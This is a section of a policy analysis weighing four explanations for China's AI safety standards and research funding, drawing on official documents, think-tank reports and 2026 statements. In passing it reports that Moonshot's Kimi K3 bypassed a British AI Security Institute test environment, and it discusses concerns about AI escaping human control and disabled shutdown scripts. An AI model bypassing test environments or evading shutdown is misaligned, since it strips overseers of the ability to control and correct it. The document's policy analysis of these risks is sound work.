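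## Four explanations of China's standards and spending

A security test for chatbots and a grant for alignment research can both come from fear of catastrophe, but officials may have other reasons for them. Analysts have offered four main explanations: concern about severe AI risks, control of content and protection of political stability, industrial policy, and influence over international rules. Most analysts combine several of them. It still helps to separate them, because each motive would lead officials to write different standards and fund different research:

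| Main motive | Subjects of standards | Timing | Force | Research money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | Deception, loss of control, help with weapons | Soon after models show new dangers | Tests that can block a release | Alignment and tests of dangerous abilities |
| Content and stability | Chatbots' answers, labels, companions | When a product reaches the public | Binding on public services | Detecting and tracing content |
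| Industrial policy | Chips, interfaces, uses in each industry | Alongside state plans to spread AI | Voluntary | More capable and reliable AI |
| International influence | Subjects with no settled rules abroad | Before international bodies decide, or around summits | Voluntary | Shared tests, and experts who can represent China |

### Concern about severe risks

Tse is the best-known proponent of this explanation. Sheehan's 2024 article shows how such a concern could have reached China's leaders. In 2021 Wen Gao, the director of a major Chinese AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on AI that improves itself until it far surpasses human intelligence. He and his co-authors argued that such AI would be catastrophic unless people developed countermeasures. When Sheehan wrote, Gao was the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top leadership body.

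Scientists like Gao sit on the government's advisory bodies, which gives them more say over policy in China than company executives have. In September 2021 the science ministry's expert committee on AI, chaired by the policy scholar Xue Lan, called for AI to be "always under human control". Xi used nearly the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative two years later.

The record supports part of this explanation. TC260's frameworks cover severe risks in growing detail, and NSFC has funded alignment. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that go further than the frameworks. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the guidelines require developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They list "operational loss of control" as a risk and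 say users should keep the final decision over what an agent does. But none of the 39 standards in the sample is specifically about frontier safety, and registration still tests for the same 31 risks.

The best objection is that the government has powers it has not used. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a proposal on LessWrong, argues that China could already require companies to adopt frontier safety policies. These policies set out which dangers a developer will test for and how it will respond if it finds them. When the proposal appeared, none of the leading Chinese companies had published one, and DeepSeek had released the weights of its v3.2 model without documenting any safety tests.

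National standards are slow to draft, which could explain why there are none yet on the newer concerns in version 3.0 of the framework. This is a less convincing explanation for the lack of standards on loss of control, which has been in the framework since 2024.

Official statements are also less convincing when their audience is foreign. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute that warns about superhuman AI, lists eleven examples of Chinese concern or willingness to cooperate. They include a speech at Davos, two briefings to the UN Security Council and an agreement between Xi and Joe Biden on nuclear weapons. Only the entry on the Third Plenum relies mainly on a document that officials wrote to guide domestic policy.

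### Content control and political stability

Content control best explains the binding rules. Sheehan and Singer call control over politically sensitive content the core driver of those rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. In July 2026, people close to Chinese regulators similarly told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Graylin and colleagues also report comparatively little attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse.

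According to *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), the early AI rules aimed to stop chatbots from weakening the party's control of the media and the internet. A chatbot can produce unlimited text that no editor has approved, so it could undermine that control unless its developer filters the answers.

This motive correctly predicts which requirements are most detailed. GB/T 45654 sets its highest keyword minimums for violations of "socialist core values". The timing also fits, since regulators dealt with recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots as each became a mass product. The little evidence on research funding fits too. In Shanghai's grants for research on large models, the three projects closest to safety all concern tracing or identifying content.

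Political stability is a broader aim than censorship. Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that worry about AI taking jobs has risen sharply over the past two years among ordinary people, policy experts and probably senior officials. The party is now also concerned about the public's anxiety. Local leaders have their own reasons to care because, as Graylin notes, their superiors judge them partly on job creation and social stability. But none of the 39 standards is about employment, so this concern has so far affected official documents more than standards.

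Content control does not explain why TC260 writes about pathogens and disabled shutdown scripts, since neither matters for policing political speech. Regulators have also extended their tools to companion chatbots and agents. The rules on companions still fit a concern with social order, but a rule to stop an agent from leaking a company's files has little to do with social order.

In some cases, concerns about stability and severe risk lead to the same rule. Sheehan and Singer describe the party's fear that AI could escape human control, and therefore the party's control. An official who feared human extinction and one who cared only about keeping the party in power would both want a reliable way to shut down an AI system. They would differ more over unreleased models, which matter for severe risks but hardly for content control. China's registration requirement does not cover unreleased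 models, so its scope fits content control better.

### Industrial policy

Of the 39 standards, 34 are mainly about something other than safety, as one would expect if officials mainly wanted to build a market.

Sheehan said in an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) that Xi sees AI as something that can improve a huge number of industries, and that the "AI+" plan applies it to manufacturing, science and other fields. A factory manager is more likely to buy an AI system after comparing it with competing systems and checking that it works with the factory's machines. Standards make both easier by providing common tests and interfaces.

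Standards can also bring some order to local investment. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* quotes official warnings against "disorderly competition and blind expansion" under AI+. Common standards would make it easier to tell which products are good, though they would not stop cities from backing similar companies.

The industrial policy explanation also predicts that most standards will be voluntary and that research money will go mainly to capabilities. Both are true. Even the few safety projects in the national AI programme's first call of 2026 were about making AI more reliable for scientists.

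The main problem with this explanation is that a government that cared only about growth would not impose the costs and delays of registration on companies. In the collection by Graylin and colleagues, Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance, says that the State Council told regulators to issue timely, narrow prohibitions and avoid deterring innovation in good faith. This would explain why the rules are lighter than they could be, but not why officials wanted them at all.

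The timing of standards is also ambiguous evidence. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a balance between control and growth that has moved in cycles since 2017, depending on how leaders saw China's technological and economic position. A burst of safety standards could therefore follow either a new worry about AI or new confidence that Chinese companies can bear the cost.

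### Influence over international rules

Chinese officials have often said they fear exclusion from international governance. If other countries settle the rules first, Chinese companies may have to redesign their products to sell them abroad. China therefore has a reason to join international talks early, propose standards and offer other governments a model to copy. Sheehan suggested this may be why China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on frontier AI risks, at a British summit in 2023. Signing created no new duties and kept China in the international talks.

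The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the largest recent example. It is based in Shanghai, and twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Its members include Russia and Brazil but not the United States, Britain or the EU. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) reports that observers see it as an attempt to set up a parallel, Chinese-led track.

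Graylin sets out two readings of WAICO. In the competitive one, China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. In the complementary one, WAICO will provide much the same training and computing power as a fund the UN has proposed. Graylin thinks the competitive reading correctly describes China's intentions and the complementary one correctly describes what WAICO will do. Xi's first promises were practical: 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with ASEAN and the African Union.

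Diplomacy explains the timing of some Chinese safety initiatives. CnAISDA's leaders launched it at the Paris summit, and the government announced its Global AI Governance Action Plan at an international conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan contained detailed safety proposals, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found it unclear how China would carry them out. Documents written partly for foreign governments often leave this unclear.

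Diplomacy is a much weaker explanation for the domestic standards. Few foreign governments would want a test for violations of "socialist core values", and TC260 releases its frameworks at a domestic event. Even on the risks of generative AI, where China leads the ISO/IEC project, many of the Chinese experts want a separate national standard first.

### Evidence that fits two explanations

Some of the most often cited evidence fits two explanations equally well. The last column of the table lists possible ways to tell them apart.

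| Evidence | Explanations it fits | What would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that let people stop an agent | Severe risks; stability | Whether they cover models before public release |
| Tests of an AI system's reliability | Severe risks; industrial policy | Whether a bad result can delay a launch |
| Signing a declaration on frontier risks | Severe risks; international influence | Whether rules at home change afterwards |
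| A common format for AI labels | Content control; industrial policy | Which missing labels officials punish |
| Leading an ISO/IEC project | Industrial policy; international influence | Whether Chinese exporters use the result |

A remark by Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang at Davos in January 2025 has the same problem. Ding said that nobody can accelerate with confidence if the brakes are not under control. Tse quotes this as evidence that Chinese leaders treat safety as a prerequisite, but an official who wanted to go faster and saw safety as a means to that end would say the same thing.

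### Tse and AI Frontiers

Tse wrote the Time op-ed to rebut an American argument that China does not care about AI safety, so the United States would only fall behind by regulating. Besides the standards count, Tse cited a Politburo study session in April 2025 at which Xi warned of "unprecedented" risks, and a national emergency plan that lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Tse also cited the assessments required before launch, the removal of more than 3,500 AI products from the market, and a doubling of papers on frontier safety within a year.

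The emergency plan is the strongest evidence on this list of concern about catastrophe, because it is a domestic document that ranks AI with other large-scale threats. The assessments and removals show that China is willing to restrict AI companies, which refutes the claim that it does not regulate AI. They are weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe, since the assessments mostly cover content.

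AI Frontiers concluded from what institutions and companies had done that frontier safety came second to development and growth. The Third Plenum had called for a system to supervise AI safety, and many observers expected a Chinese institute that would test frontier models. CnAISDA was instead a platform for talking to foreigners, with no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website. Seventeen major companies signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024, but some of them, including DeepSeek, were missing from a second round in 2025. None of the Chinese companies that had signed similar commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them.

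Triolo's account of the 2026 conference can be used to defend Tse's view. Triolo argues that foreigners who ask where China's AI safety institute is may be asking the wrong question, because China spreads the work over laboratories, standards bodies and universities. For example, Shanghai AI Lab builds the tools for testing models, while researchers in Beijing do more to define the risks. If so, a coordinating body's lack of a budget is poor evidence that the whole network has no budget. As for broken pledges, AI Frontiers itself calls compliance with the Seoul commitments patchy worldwide.

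The sceptics can answer that a network of experts still needs the power to make companies cooperate. Triolo concedes that there is little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab can demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings affect regulators' decisions. AI Frontiers had also praised the lab's tests but warned against mistaking progress for a high level of concern or action. Tse's figures mostly measure progress, and papers can double, or standards can have a record half-year, from a low starting point.

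The two sides agree on most of the facts. Tse is more convincing on whether China will accept the drawbacks of regulating AI, while AI Frontiers is more convincing on whether frontier risks are the reason it regulates. Institutions created since 2025, such as TC260's safety working group, have strengthened Tse's case somewhat, but China still does not require companies to test for deception or loss of control.

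Sheehan and Singer's account for the Carnegie Endowment allows for both positions. They expect content control to remain the priority in binding regulation, but they see an attempt to prepare for large-scale risks in version 2.0 of the framework. Officials hope that standards and tests, which companies help write and which can be revised quickly, will provide guardrails without burdensome new laws. Sheehan and Singer judge that, for now, China gives more weight to development than to risk in both its statements and its actions.

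In his interview with Thompson, Sheehan gives a reason this could change. He says people in the United States interpret each new event as a sign of how close artificial general intelligence is, while China's leaders have no such fixed conclusion in mind and judge each piece of evidence as it arrives. If he is right, their concern should grow after visible incidents, as it did with OpenClaw.

### Many standards and little visible funding

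China issues AI standards by the dozen, but few of its published research grants mention safety. The contrast looks like evidence that officials prefer writing rules to paying for research. But it sets AI standards of every kind against only the research money that carries a safety label. Sorting both by subject gives a different picture:

| Subject | Standards | Who pays to meet them | Visible public research money |
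|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Several, enforced through registration or mandatory | Companies | Small grants for detection and tracing |
| Frontier safety | None in the sample of 39 | Nobody has to | Small grants for alignment and evaluation |
| General AI development | Most of the total | Companies that choose to adopt them | National programmes and many grants |

For frontier safety there is hardly a gap, because both the standards and the labelled funding are scarce.

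For content, the state does seem to govern through requirements that companies pay to meet. A company that registers a chatbot pays for its own tests and filters. Companies and institutes also do much of the drafting, so a standard costs the government little. Company spending on compliance could be large without appearing in any science budget. The state also needs little new research to support these requirements, because keyword lists and content classifiers are familiar technology.

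Companies have no such duty to test for deception or dangerous knowledge, so the same arrangement cannot explain why frontier research gets so little funding labelled as safety. The labelled amount is small partly because general grants and block funding also pay for such research without a safety label.

Part of the shortage is probably real. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that in both China and the United States, the bodies with authority over AI lack the specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models, and the bodies with the expertise often lack authority. If the CAC had a large hidden budget for frontier tests, it would probably have built more of this capacity. This evidence is not conclusive, because the United States has the same problem despite committing more money to work labelled as AI safety.

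Companies may also be relying on foreign research. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who spoke to Thompson, thinks Chinese laboratories are more serious about building general AI than most observers believe. He says they see themselves as fast followers who can use American work on alignment and security. This would save money as long as American developers publish their methods and those methods work on Chinese models. If either condition failed, China would be short of experts.

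### Official statements in 2026

Statements from 2026 can be used to check these explanations, since most of the standards and grants in the record come from earlier decisions. In July, Xi told the World AI Conference that AI should "always remain under human control" and that authorities should watch for risks from the technology itself and from its effects. Because that speech had a large foreign audience, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, is better evidence of what officials tell each other.

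Qing Yuan's *Qiushi* essay of 16 November says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion, and could threaten human survival. The party's own journal has thus published ideas close to those in Gao's 2021 paper. Eleven days later, *Qiushi*'s website ran the essay's section on risks as a separate article and kept the warning.

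All four motives appear in the same essay:

- **Severe risks:** the passage on loss of control, and a call to keep AI under human control.
- **Content and stability:** warnings about deepfakes that stirred up public opinion in several countries.
- **Industrial policy:** a call to leave companies reasonable room to experiment.
- **International influence:** a complaint that developing countries have no voice in setting standards, and praise for WAICO.

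The essay's proposals are much milder than its warning. It suggests that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate alerts, public health and disaster relief. It also calls for faster research on trustworthy AI, identifying risks, tracing vulnerabilities and detecting deepfakes, but mentions no budget or agency. None of these proposals requires testing models for deception.

Other officials worried about different dangers. According to The Straits Times, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned on 13 September that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical information infrastructure. This is a concern about severe risk, but from foreign technology. It could lead the government to spend more on cyber defence and Chinese models without placing new limits on Chinese developers. Yet a month earlier, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi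 K3, had bypassed a test environment run by the British AI Security Institute.

In private conversations, some influential members of China's policy community have expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in slowing down, according to *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026). The public reaction to American proposals for a slowdown might still suggest that the warnings are insincere. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and tighter chip controls on China. A foreign ministry spokesperson dismissed it as "fearmongering". The paper found that state media mainly attacked the essay's comments about China and barely discussed the slowdown itself, and that Chinese experts were mostly sceptical of Amodei's motives or of whether the plan could work.

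In an interview with People's Daily (2026), Zeng Yi, who heads Beijing's AI safety institute, said it would be better to slow down slightly and lay solid foundations for safety than to rush towards disaster. He also doubted that training models on human feedback, a common alignment method, would work on superintelligent AI, and called for new approaches. The interview is not a statement of government policy, but the Communist Party's main newspaper chose to print it.

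These domestic publications suggest that talk of losing control of AI is not just diplomacy, but they do not yet show that concern about severe risks drives China's standards or research budgets. The May guidelines on agents are the closest official link between the warnings and what developers must do, but they too concern products that people already use.
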